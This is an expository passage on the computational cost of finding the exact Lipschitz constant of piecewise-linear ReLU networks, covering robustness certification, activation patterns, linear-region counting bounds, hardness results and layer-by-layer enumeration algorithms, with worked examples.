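# Why the exact Lipschitz constant of a piecewise-linear neural network is expensive to compute

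## The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network and its linear pieces

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. If the constant is 5, the output never changes by more than five times the change in the input, and 5 is the smallest factor for which this holds. For a neural network, a function that alternates matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear units, the constant measures how much a small change in the input can change the output.

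The most common unit today is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(0, z). It keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs is linear on each of many polyhedral pieces of its input space, so its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope on any piece. Finding it exactly takes a lot of computation, mainly because there can be so many pieces.

In symbols, for a function f with any number of inputs and outputs,

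L(f) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs x ≠ y.

A Lipschitz constant depends on how distance is measured, so it is always stated with its norms. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, allow different norms for inputs and outputs, and also allow x and y to be restricted to a chosen region. The constant over such a region is called local, and it is never larger than the global constant, which covers all inputs. Some authors call any valid upper bound "a Lipschitz constant", but here the phrase means the smallest valid one.

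### Why security work wants it

Security researchers became interested in the Lipschitz constant because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly, often invisibly, so that a trained network gives a wrong answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) lists flipped image labels, displaced bounding boxes in object detectors and failures of anomaly detectors among the effects. Szegedy and his co-workers, who coined the term "adversarial examples", explained this fragility by treating the network as a chain of operators and bounding how much each can amplify a disturbance. They found that the bounds were very large.

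Testing alone does not settle whether a network is safe. An attack algorithm that finds a damaging perturbation of size 0.3 shows that 0.3 is enough to fool the network, but an attack that finds nothing may have been too weak. The 2018 report *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* notes that attacks give an upper bound on the perturbation needed to fool a model, while a security guarantee requires a lower bound.

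A Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the size of any perturbation that changes a classifier's prediction. Suppose the classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let g be the score of the class predicted at the original input minus the score of some other class, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. A perturbation δ can lower g by at most L‖δ‖, so if g starts at m, it cannot reach zero until L‖δ‖ reaches m. If the predicted class leads every other class by at least m, and every such score difference has Lipschitz constant at most L, no perturbation smaller than m/L changes the prediction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) draws this as a double cone starting from the value of g at the input. Since g can fall no faster than slope −L, the prediction is safe until the cone touches zero.

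Suppose three classes score 5, 3 and 1 at some input. The difference between the first and second scores has Lipschitz constant 4, and the difference between the first and third has Lipschitz constant 10. The second class needs a perturbation of at least 2/4 = 0.5 to match the first, and the third needs at least 4/10 = 0.4. The third class therefore sets the limit, even though it has the lowest score, and no perturbation smaller than 0.4 can change the predicted class. A simpler bound uses only the smallest margin, m = 2, and the largest constant, L = 10. It gives 0.2, which is valid but half as large.

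Sometimes the available constant K describes the whole vector of scores instead of the differences between scores. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, show that if the p-norm measures both inputs and scores, each difference has constant at most 2^(1−1/p) · K. For the Euclidean norm that factor is √2, and the guaranteed radius becomes m/(√2 K). This factor may explain why two papers report different radii from what looks like the same constant.

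A local constant gives a larger radius, but if L holds only inside a ball of radius R around the input, the guaranteed radius is the smaller of m/L and R, as Weng and colleagues state. This is because L does not bound the slopes outside the ball.

Overestimating L only shrinks the guaranteed radius, but underestimating it can make the guarantee false. Security work can therefore use upper bounds but not underestimates, and the exact value is the tightest upper bound. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used the link between the margin and the Lipschitz constant to certify networks too complicated for earlier methods, and then trained networks to enlarge the certified radius. Brau and colleagues caution that a certified prediction is stable but may still be confidently wrong.

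They also point out that every feed-forward network made of standard layers, excluding attention layers, has a Lipschitz constant. After training, though, its value is unknown.

### Activation patterns and linear pieces

A ReLU network with ℓ weight matrices computes

f(x) = W_ℓ ReLU( ⋯ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) ⋯ ) + b_ℓ,

where ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. The W's are weight matrices and the b's are constant vectors called biases. There are ℓ − 1 hidden layers, and this count of hidden layers serves as the measure of depth throughout. (Papers that also count the output layer call a network with one hidden layer "2-layer".) Several other common units are piecewise linear as well; Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, list leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of blocking them, along with max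 pooling and maxout.

At any given input, each ReLU unit is either on, because its incoming value is positive, or off. The activation pattern at that input is the list of these states, 1 for on and 0 for off. Fix the pattern and the nonlinearity disappears: an on unit passes its value unchanged, an off unit outputs zero, and every layer becomes an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Collect the states of layer i in a diagonal matrix D_i with ones for the units that are on and zeros for the rest. The chain rule then gives the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs:

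J = W_ℓ D_(ℓ−1) W_(ℓ−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, write the constant in this form for general activation functions, with the units' derivatives on the diagonals. For ReLUs, those derivatives are 0 or 1. The biases do not appear in the product and affect the constant only by helping determine which patterns occur and where.

The inputs that share one pattern form an intersection of half-spaces, which is a convex set with flat sides and may be empty. In the first hidden layer, a unit switches where a linear function of x crosses a threshold, so each unit cuts the input space along a hyperplane (a line, when there are two inputs). On any set where the first layer's pattern is fixed, the values entering the second layer are also affine in x, so its units cut that set along hyperplanes too, and so on through the network. Over the whole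 input space, the boundary of a deep unit bends, but only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, as *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves for almost all choices of weights.

From here on, a linear piece is the set of inputs that share an activation pattern, provided the set has an interior and does not collapse to a lower-dimensional set such as a line or a point. A pattern is reachable if some open set of inputs produces it. A network with n units has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, many of which may be unreachable.

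Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. Some count activation patterns, while others count the sets on which the function itself is affine, regardless of which units are active. Their example network has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and it computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven regions if every occurring pattern counts, five if only patterns that occur on a full-dimensional set count, four under a definition that asks for the fewest convex polyhedra, and three under the remaining definitions.

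On the wedge where y > x > 0, the first two units of each hidden layer are on and the third is off. Multiplying out W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ gives (−1, 0), which matches f = −x there. The choice among the full-dimensional definitions of a piece doesn't affect the Lipschitz constant, because merging two neighbouring pieces with the same slope changes the number of pieces but not the largest slope.

### Why the constant is the largest slope over the pieces

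If a function defined on the whole input space has a finite Lipschitz constant, then its Jacobian exists at almost every point, and the constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian's norm over those points. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, each with a single Jacobian, so the supremum is a maximum over a finite list. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an elementary two-part proof for networks with one output.

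Let a_C be the gradient of f on piece C, which for a single output is the Jacobian written as a vector. Let M be the largest value of |a_C · v| over all pieces C and all unit vectors v. We claim that L(f) = M.

The constant is at least M. Since f is affine on the steepest piece, a step in the steepest direction that starts inside the piece and is short enough to stay there changes the output by exactly M times the length of the step.

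It is also at most M. Take any two inputs x and y, and walk from x to y in a straight line, h = y − x. The walk passes through finitely many pieces, changing from one to the next at fractions 0 = t₀ < t₁ < ⋯ < t_k = 1 of the way. Between t_(j−1) and t_j the function is affine with some gradient a_j, so it changes by (t_j − t_(j−1)) a_j · h, which is no larger in size than (t_j − t_(j−1)) M‖h‖. By the triangle inequality the total change is at most the sum of the sizes of these changes. The fractions add up to 1, so the sum is at most M‖h‖. Hence |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ M‖y − x‖ for every pair. (If part of the walk runs along a boundary, the formula of either neighbouring piece gives the right values there, because f is continuous.)

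The second half of the proof works because changes on different pieces can cancel, but their total can't exceed the steepest slope times the distance between the two points. The proof also holds for a local constant if the region is convex, such as a ball or a box, because the straight line between any two of its points then stays inside it. The local constant depends only on the pieces that overlap the region's interior.

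What remains is to compute the largest |a · v| over directions v of length 1. This number is the dual norm of a, and it depends on how one measures the input change:

- For the 2-norm, ordinary Euclidean length, the best direction is along a itself, and the dual norm is again the Euclidean length of a.
- For the ∞-norm, every coordinate may move by up to 1 independently. The best choice moves each one in the direction of its slope, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute entries of a. This is the usual setting for images in which an attacker may change every pixel a little.
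- For the 1-norm, the coordinates share a total budget of 1. It pays to spend all of it on the steepest coordinate, so the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of a.

For a network with several outputs, the operator norm of the Jacobian replaces the dual norm. The operator norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, measured in the chosen input and output norms. If both are 2-norms, it is the largest singular value. Jordan and Dimakis prove the corresponding theorem for any pair of norms. They also handle the kinks between pieces, because the chain rule can give a wrong Jacobian there. This matters for the mixed-integer programs they build on the theorem.

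### A network with seven pieces

The following network has two inputs, one hidden layer of three units and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 1).

The rows of W₁ are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), the biases are 0, 0 and 1, and W₂ = (1, 1, −1). The Jacobian W₂D₁W₁ is therefore the sum of (1, 1) if the first unit is on, (1, −1) if the second is on, and −(1, 0) if the third is on. The first unit turns on or off at the line x₂ = −x₁, the second at x₂ = x₁, and the third at x₁ = −1. These three lines cut the plane into seven pieces. The last three columns of the table give the dual norm of the gradient for each way of measuring the input change.

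| Pattern | Where | Gradient | 1-norm inputs | 2-norm inputs | ∞-norm inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right of both diagonals | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | above both diagonals, x₁ > −1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | below both diagonals, x₁ > −1 | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | above both diagonals, x₁ < −1 | (1, 1) | 1 | √2 | 2 |
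| 010 | below both diagonals, x₁ < −1 | (1, −1) | 1 | √2 | 2 |
| 000 | left of both diagonals, x₁ < −1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | nowhere | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The global constant is the largest entry in the relevant column among the first seven rows: 1 for the 1-norm, √2 for the 2-norm and 2 for the ∞-norm. Below, the norm is the 2-norm unless stated otherwise. The inputs (−2, 3) and (−1.5, 3.5), which both lie in the piece with pattern 100, attain the constant √2. The function rises from 1 to 2 between them over a distance of √0.5, and 1/√0.5 = √2. All seven gradients differ, so the six definitions of a linear region give the same count for this network.

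The eighth pattern, 110, cannot occur. If the first two units are on, then x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ > 0, and adding these gives x₁ > 0. But the third unit is off only when x₁ ≤ −1. If the pattern could occur, the gradient there would be (2, 0) and the Lipschitz constant would be 2.

So a method that takes the maximum over all 2³ activation patterns without checking which are reachable gives a Lipschitz constant of 2. This is too large by a factor of √2 for the 2-norm and by a factor of 2 for the 1-norm. It happens to be correct for the ∞-norm, because two reachable pieces also have dual norm 2.

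The line from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) crosses several pieces and illustrates the proof by walking. Along it, the function stays at 0 until x₁ = −1, falls by 1 between there and the origin, and then rises by 2. The net change is 1 over a distance of 4, a ratio of 0.25, although the slope has size 1 along most of the line. Comparing function values at distant points can therefore badly understate the Lipschitz constant, which is one reason to work with gradients.

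If the input is restricted to the box where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the third unit receives at least 0.5, so it is always on. Only the first two units are undecided, meaning that each may be on or off within the box. Four pieces remain, with patterns 111, 101, 011 and 001. Their gradients all have length 1, so the local constant is 1. On this box, the function equals max(|x₁|, |x₂|) − 1.

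The choice of constant affects the radius that can be certified. Suppose f is the score of class A minus the score of class B, so that class A wins where f is positive. At the input (3, 0), f = 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. The value 2 from the unreachable pattern would guarantee a radius of 2/2 = 1, while the exact global constant gives 2/√2, about 1.41. A ball of radius 2 around (3, 0) lies entirely in the piece with pattern 111, where the constant is 1, so the local constant guarantees a radius of 2. No larger radius is possible, because f falls to zero at (1, 0), exactly 2 away. If the ball's radius exceeds about 4.12, it extends past the corner (−1, 1) into a piece of slope √2, and the guaranteed radius drops back to 1.41.

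The same method works for a ReLU network of any size and, with a convex region, for local constants too. For each linear piece, we multiply out the Jacobian for its pattern and compute the norm, and the largest norm is the Lipschitz constant. The multiplication and the norm are routine for a single output, so the difficulty lies in visiting every piece and depends on how many there are.

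## How many linear pieces a network can have

### One hidden layer

For a network with a single hidden layer, counting the pieces means counting the parts into which n hyperplanes, one for each unit, divide a space of d dimensions. Zaslavsky solved this problem in 1975: there are at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ⋯ + C(n, d)

parts, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j objects from n. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, start from this formula and extend the count to deeper networks. The hyperplanes reach the maximum exactly when they are in general position, which roughly means that nudging them doesn't change the count. Random hyperplanes almost always are.

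The formula comes from adding hyperplanes one at a time. The earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into parts, and each part splits one existing piece in two. So the nth hyperplane adds as many pieces as n − 1 hyperplanes make in a space of d − 1 dimensions. In a plane, the first line makes two pieces. The second line is cut into two parts by the first, so it adds two pieces. The third line is cut into three parts by the other two, so it adds three, which gives the seven pieces of the example network f.

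For 20 units the maximum depends strongly on the number of inputs:

| Inputs (d) | Largest number of pieces | Share of the 2²⁰ conceivable patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 211 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 21,700 | 2% |
| 10 | 616,666 | 59% |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 | 100% |

When n is much larger than d, the last term of the sum dominates and the count is close to n^d/d!. When d is at least n, every on/off pattern is reachable, because the n weight vectors in general position are then linearly independent and every combination of incoming values comes from some input.

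### How depth multiplies the pieces

A second layer can cut each existing piece again, and with the right weights it repeats the same cuts in many places at once. The tent map shows how this works with one input:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

Between 0 and 1/2, only the first unit is on, and T rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2. Between 1/2 and 1, both units are on, and T falls back to 0 with slope −2. T therefore folds the interval [0, 1] in half and stretches it back to its full length.

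A second copy of T can take the output of the first as its input. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces the whole tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, so T(T(x)) traces the tent again in reverse. T(T(x)) therefore has four pieces, with breaks at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and every further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies make a network with ten hidden layers of two units each, because the weights of each layer can absorb the sum 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) from the layer before. These 20 units produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces on [0, 1], whereas 20 units in a single layer produce at most 21.

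Each copy multiplies the slope by 2 or −2, so all 1,024 pieces have slope 1,024 or −1,024. The Lipschitz constant on [0, 1] is therefore 1,024 and can be computed from any one piece. A large number of pieces doesn't by itself make the constant hard to compute.

Uneven folds give the pieces slopes of different sizes. Huchette and colleagues describe a zigzag built from four units per layer, with slopes 4, −4, 2.5 and −10 on intervals of length 0.25, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.1. Five such layers also use 20 units and produce 4⁵ = 1,024 pieces. The slope on each piece is the product of five of these slopes, one from each layer. The steepest piece has a slope of size 100,000 but is 1/100,000 long, so a random point in [0, 1] has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing on it.

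Montúfar and colleagues extended the folding construction to several inputs. They proved that a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_h, each at least d, can have at least

⌊n₁/d⌋^d · ⌊n₂/d⌋^d ⋯ ⌊n_(h−1)/d⌋^d · [C(n_h, 0) + ⋯ + C(n_h, d)]

pieces, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. To get this number, they split each layer except the last into d groups and let each group read a single coordinate. A group of p = ⌊n/d⌋ units folds its coordinate p times. Together the d groups divide a box into a grid of p^d smaller boxes and map each of them onto the same unit cube. That is where each factor ⌊n/d⌋^d comes from. The last layer cuts the unit cube with hyperplanes in general position, which gives the final factor, and those cuts reappear in every box of the grid.

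With two inputs and three hidden layers of ten units each, the formula gives 5² · 5² · 56 = 35,000 pieces, while a single hidden layer of 30 units has at most 466.

The upper bound also comes from counting pieces layer by layer. The n units of a layer cut each piece from the earlier layers along at most n hyperplanes, so the layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most C(n, 0) + ⋯ + C(n, d). In the example that factor is 56, so three layers make at most 56³ = 175,616 pieces, about five times the lower bound.

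For a fixed d, each layer's factor grows like n^d, so h layers together give at most O(n^(hd)) pieces. The exponent includes d because the hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space, and h because the layers' factors multiply. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit this bound to Raghu and co-workers and prove a sharper version. For fixed d and h, the lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues grows with the same power of n. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, summarise the literature as showing that the maximum grows exponentially with both the input dimension and the number of hidden layers, provided that the layers are wider than the input.

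When the inputs outnumber the units, depth lowers the maximum. Take four units and at least four inputs. In one layer, the units can make 2⁴ = 16 pieces. Now put two units in each of two layers:

- Where both first-layer units are on, the second layer receives two independent values and can make four pieces.
- Where only one is on, the second layer receives a single varying value, and its two units can make three pieces. This happens on two first-layer pieces, which gives six.
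- Where both are off, the second layer receives a constant and makes no cut, so there is one piece.

Serra and colleagues proved that when the input dimension is at least the total number of units, a deep network with layers of equal width has a smaller maximum number of linear pieces than a single layer with the same number of units. Their bound for two layers of ten units is 616,666 pieces, compared with a maximum of 1,048,576 for a single layer of 20.

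### Random and trained networks

The folding constructions use carefully chosen weights. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that when the weights and biases are random, as they are before training, the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to the number of units times the length of the segment. Arranging the same units in more layers doesn't make this average grow exponentially.

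Along the segment, a new piece begins wherever some unit's incoming value crosses zero and the unit switches. If slopes are moderate, the value can't make many wide swings over a short segment. It could make many narrow ones, but these cross zero only if the bias places zero inside their narrow range, which a random bias rarely does. Each unit therefore switches a constant number of times on average. In the tent-map network, by contrast, the bias of the second unit in every layer is exactly in the middle of the range of incoming values.

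Hanin and Rolnick use Telgarsky's sawtooth network, which has 2ⁿ teeth and only 3n + 4 units, to illustrate how fragile such constructions are. Adding random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases removes most of the teeth. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a small enough change to the weights never reduces the number of pieces, because every piece has some volume. Random weights therefore have a positive, though possibly tiny, probability of producing a network with exponentially many pieces. This is consistent with the sawtooth example, because noise of 0.1 is large compared with the teeth of a deep sawtooth.

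Training could in principle find weights that fold. To check whether it does, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks for 20 passes through the training data of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. The networks classified 95% to 98% of test images correctly. The number of pieces along a line through the origin and a random training image started very close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training and then rose, but stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value.

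Their other 2019 paper, on activation patterns, covers inputs of any dimension. There, Hanin and Rolnick proved that for a random network with N units in total, the average number of pieces that meet a cube is at most

volume of the cube × (T·N)^d / d!

if N is at least d, and at most the volume times 2^N otherwise. The cube must be larger than a certain minimum size. T depends on how large the units' gradients are and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth matters only through T, and for standard random weights its effect is small when the layers are wide compared with the number of layers.

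Over the whole input space, they expect about N^d/d! pieces, the same as for one layer of N units. They argue that within any piece made by the earlier layers, a deep unit cuts along a hyperplane about as random as a first-layer hyperplane, so each unit adds roughly as many pieces wherever it sits in the network. This part of the argument is heuristic, but their experiments support it.

In one of these experiments, which should have favoured a large number of pieces, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The heuristic predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 pieces, and the networks started near that number. The count rose during training, and rose further when there was more to memorise, until the task became too hard and training failed. It never exceeded a small multiple of the starting value. Montúfar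 and colleagues' construction gives a network of the same shape at least 34,668,544 pieces, more than 7,000 times the predicted number.

The evidence comes from small fully connected networks on simple tasks, and Hanin and Rolnick note that nothing guarantees that T stays bounded during training.

Even so, a typical network with many inputs has an enormous number of pieces. The expression N^d/d! does not depend on depth, but it has the number of inputs, d, in the exponent. With 1,000 units, it gives 1,000 pieces for one input, 500,000 for two, and about 2.8 × 10²³ for ten. The expression has this form because, in d dimensions, a typical corner of a piece is a point where the boundaries of d units meet, and there are about N^d/d! ways to choose d units out of N.

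For high-dimensional inputs, the first layer alone can produce exponentially many activation patterns, without any folding. With 784 inputs and 100 first-layer units, almost any choice of weights makes all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) first-layer patterns reachable. Later layers can subdivide the resulting pieces, but they can't merge activation patterns.

*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) describes earlier measurements in which pieces moved away from the data points and towards the decision boundary late in training. If that holds generally, a small region around a typical input contains fewer pieces than the average density suggests, and one near the decision boundary contains more. According to *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), training options also change the number and size of the pieces, and many neighbouring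 pieces in trained networks have similar slopes. Computing the exact maximum still requires accounting for every piece that a bound doesn't rule out.

### What a bounded region leaves

A local constant depends only on the pieces that meet the chosen region. For example, only four of f's seven pieces meet the small box from earlier. The ten-layer tent map has 1,024 pieces on [0, 1] but only 32 on [0, 1/32]. Its local constant on the smaller interval is still 1,024 because every piece is equally steep.

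Hanin and Rolnick's bound is proportional to the region's volume, so shrinking the region can reduce the bound greatly in high dimensions. For example, halving the side of a ten-dimensional cube divides the bound by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, as long as the cube stays above the minimum size.

A region must be very small to contain only one piece. In their MNIST experiments, Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from 10,000 random inputs to the nearest boundary between pieces. The average stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of units. For a network with 192 units, this is roughly 0.002 to 0.008, so a ball of Euclidean radius 0.1 around such an input will nearly always contain a boundary.

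They also counted all the pieces that intersect a square in the plane through three MNIST images. For a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, there were about 40,000. The square is two-dimensional, while the input space has 784 dimensions, and any region that contains the square intersects at least as many pieces.

A region with u undecided units contains at most 2ᵘ linear pieces. For example, a region where 15 of 100 units are undecided has at most 32,768 pieces, while the whole input space may have 2¹⁰⁰.

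Serra and colleagues were the first to count exactly the linear pieces of trained networks in a bounded region. They trained ten networks on MNIST for each way of dividing 22 hidden units between two layers, then counted the pieces in the box where every pixel lies between 0 and 1. The 22 units have about 4.2 million conceivable activation patterns, few enough for an exact count by mixed-integer programming. The counts changed with the layer widths in much the same way as the theoretical upper bound, which is lower when a narrow layer comes early.

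Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, then tried to bring the upper bound closer to these exact counts by identifying units that can't switch, either in the whole box or on particular pieces of it. This closed 98.3% of the gap between the earlier bound and the exact count with 21 units in the first layer and one in the second, 73.1% with one unit in the first layer and 21 in the second, and no more than 1% when both layers had at least eight units. The box contains every possible image, so most units can probably switch within it, and ruling that out for many units takes a much smaller region.

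### How hard it is to count the pieces

Zaslavsky's formula is quick to evaluate, but it gives the exact count only when the hyperplanes are in general position. The following network has three inputs and three units, and its hyperplanes are not in general position:

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₁ − x₃).

The formula allows 2³ = 8 pieces. Each unit compares two of the three inputs, and two of the eight activation patterns are impossible. One would require x₁ > x₂, x₂ > x₃ and x₃ > x₁, and the other would require all three inequalities reversed. That leaves six pieces, one for each ordering of the inputs.

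The same construction works for any graph, with an input for each vertex and a unit for each edge. A pattern directs each edge from the larger input to the smaller, and it is reachable exactly when the directed edges form no cycle. The number of pieces is therefore the number of ways to direct the edges without a cycle.

Linial proved that counting those ways is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check, such as the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and a #P-complete problem is also in the class itself. Stargalla and colleagues used Linial's result to prove that counting the pieces of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard.

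The proof by Stargalla and colleagues covers all six definitions of a linear region. The six counts always rank in the same order, from activation patterns, which give the largest, to sets of inputs that share one affine function, which give the smallest. In the hard networks, though, all six counts are equal. Stargalla and colleagues orient the units so that some input turns all of them on, and show that every piece then has its own slope.

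With two hidden layers, it is already NP-complete to decide whether the function has more than one piece, under the four definitions that depend only on the function. The proof turns a logical formula with n variables into a network with n inputs. Near each corner of the cube {0, 1}ⁿ that satisfies the formula, the network has a small bump, and everywhere else its output is zero. If the formula has no solution, the function is zero everywhere and has a single piece. (With one hidden layer, the same question takes only polynomial time, because it is enough to check whether the kinks along each hyperplane cancel.)

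Approximate counting is hard for the same reason. Adding the outputs of k copies of this network, each with its own inputs, gives a larger network. If the formula has no solution, the larger network still has one piece. If it has a solution, each copy has at least two pieces, so the larger network has at least 2ᵏ. An algorithm that could reliably distinguish 1 from 2ᵏ would decide whether the formula has a solution. Since k can grow almost as fast as the total number of inputs, even a very rough guaranteed estimate is NP-hard. For networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1.

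Stargalla and colleagues also give a lower bound on running time that depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(o(n)) time. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses each contain three literals. If the conjecture is true, no algorithm can exactly count the linear pieces of a network with n inputs and two or more hidden layers in 2^(o(n)) time.

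The results for two or more layers don't cover counts of activation patterns. Counting patterns exactly is #P-hard, but whether approximating the count is also hard remains open. With one hidden layer, the difficulty of approximate counting is open under every definition of a linear piece.

Serra and Ramalingam compute a probable lower bound on the number of patterns by adding random parity conditions, such as requiring that an odd number of units in a small random group be on. Each condition removes about half of the patterns. If some reachable pattern usually satisfies r conditions, there are probably more than 2^(r−1) patterns. On networks with many pieces, this was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting, but it still uses an integer-programming solver, which may take exponential time.

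Exact counting doesn't need much memory, at least under three of the six definitions. To count activation patterns, Stargalla and colleagues go through all 2^N on/off lists, use linear programming to check in polynomial time whether each is reachable, and add one to a counter if it is. The same memory can be reused for the next list. Storing every affine function already found could take exponential memory, so to count distinct affine functions, their algorithm goes through all possible coefficients up to a proven size limit and, for each choice, searches the patterns for a piece with that function. Both algorithms use polynomial space but exponential time.

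## Listing every piece and its Jacobian

### Cutting the pieces one layer at a time

The most direct way to find every piece is to work through the network layer by layer. Froese and colleagues call their version ComputeRegions. For each piece found so far, the algorithm stores the inequalities that bound the piece and the affine map that gives the values entering the next layer. It starts with one piece, the whole input space, with no inequalities and the map W₁x + b₁.

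For each hidden layer, the algorithm does the following with every stored piece:

1. On the piece, each unit of the layer switches along a hyperplane (unless its incoming value is constant). The algorithm lists all the cells into which these hyperplanes divide the space. Each cell has its own on/off pattern for the layer.
2. It adds the cell's inequalities to those of the piece: the incoming value is at least zero for units that are on and at most zero for units that are off.
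3. It checks whether the combined inequalities leave a set with an interior. The hyperplanes extend beyond the piece, so some cells miss it entirely. A linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, settles this in polynomial time, for example by looking for the largest ball that satisfies all of them.
4. If the set has an interior, the algorithm keeps it as a new piece and updates the map. It replaces the rows of the off units with zeros, multiplies by the next weight matrix and adds the next bias.

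After the last hidden layer, the linear part of each stored map is the Jacobian on that piece. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among these Jacobians.

Applying the tent map T twice shows what happens at a second layer. The first layer makes three pieces, x < 0, 0 < x < 1/2 and x > 1/2, on which T(x) equals 0, 2x and 2 − 2x. The second layer's units receive T(x) and T(x) − 1/2. On the middle piece these are 2x and 2x − 1/2, so the units switch at 0 and 1/4, which divide the line into three cells. The cell x < 0 lies outside the piece, so step 3 discards it. The other two cells give pieces with slopes 4 and −4. On the right-hand piece the units switch at 3/4 and 1, which gives three pieces with slopes 4, −4 and 0. On the left-hand piece both units receive constants, so it stays undivided and has slope 0. The largest absolute slope among the resulting six pieces is 4, which is the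 Lipschitz constant.

Let n be the number of units in the widest layer, d the number of inputs, h the number of hidden layers, and N the number of bits needed to write down the network. There are O(n^(kd)) pieces after k layers, and listing the cells made by one layer's hyperplanes takes O(n^d) time. The work on layer k is at most n^((k−1)d) pieces times n^d cells, times the time for one linear program and one matrix multiplication, which is polynomial in N. The final layer dominates the sum, so the total running time is n^(hd) · poly(N). If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

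Real networks can have far fewer pieces than the worst case. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, each have five inputs and six layers of 50 units, so n^(hd) is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reports 39,835 pieces in the input range of one such network.

### Why not test every pattern

A cruder method tests every on/off list separately. Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, write down the inequalities for any such list without needing an input that produces it. Testing all the lists finds every piece. They also give a second algorithm that searches the lists more efficiently.

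A network with 44 hidden units has 2⁴⁴ activation patterns, about 1.8 × 10¹³. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 200 days. If the network has two inputs and two layers of 22 units, almost all of those tests are wasted on unreachable patterns. The first layer divides the input space into at most 254 pieces, and the second divides each of those into at most 254, so at most 64,516 patterns are reachable. ComputeRegions extends only the reachable first-layer patterns, which avoids the 2²² tests that the cruder method runs for each unreachable one.

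This advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Once the first layer has at least as many inputs as units, there is usually nothing to skip in that layer.

### Walking from piece to piece

ComputeRegions finishes no piece until it reaches the last layer, and it must hold all the unfinished ones in memory. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) instead completes one piece at a time and then moves to its neighbours.

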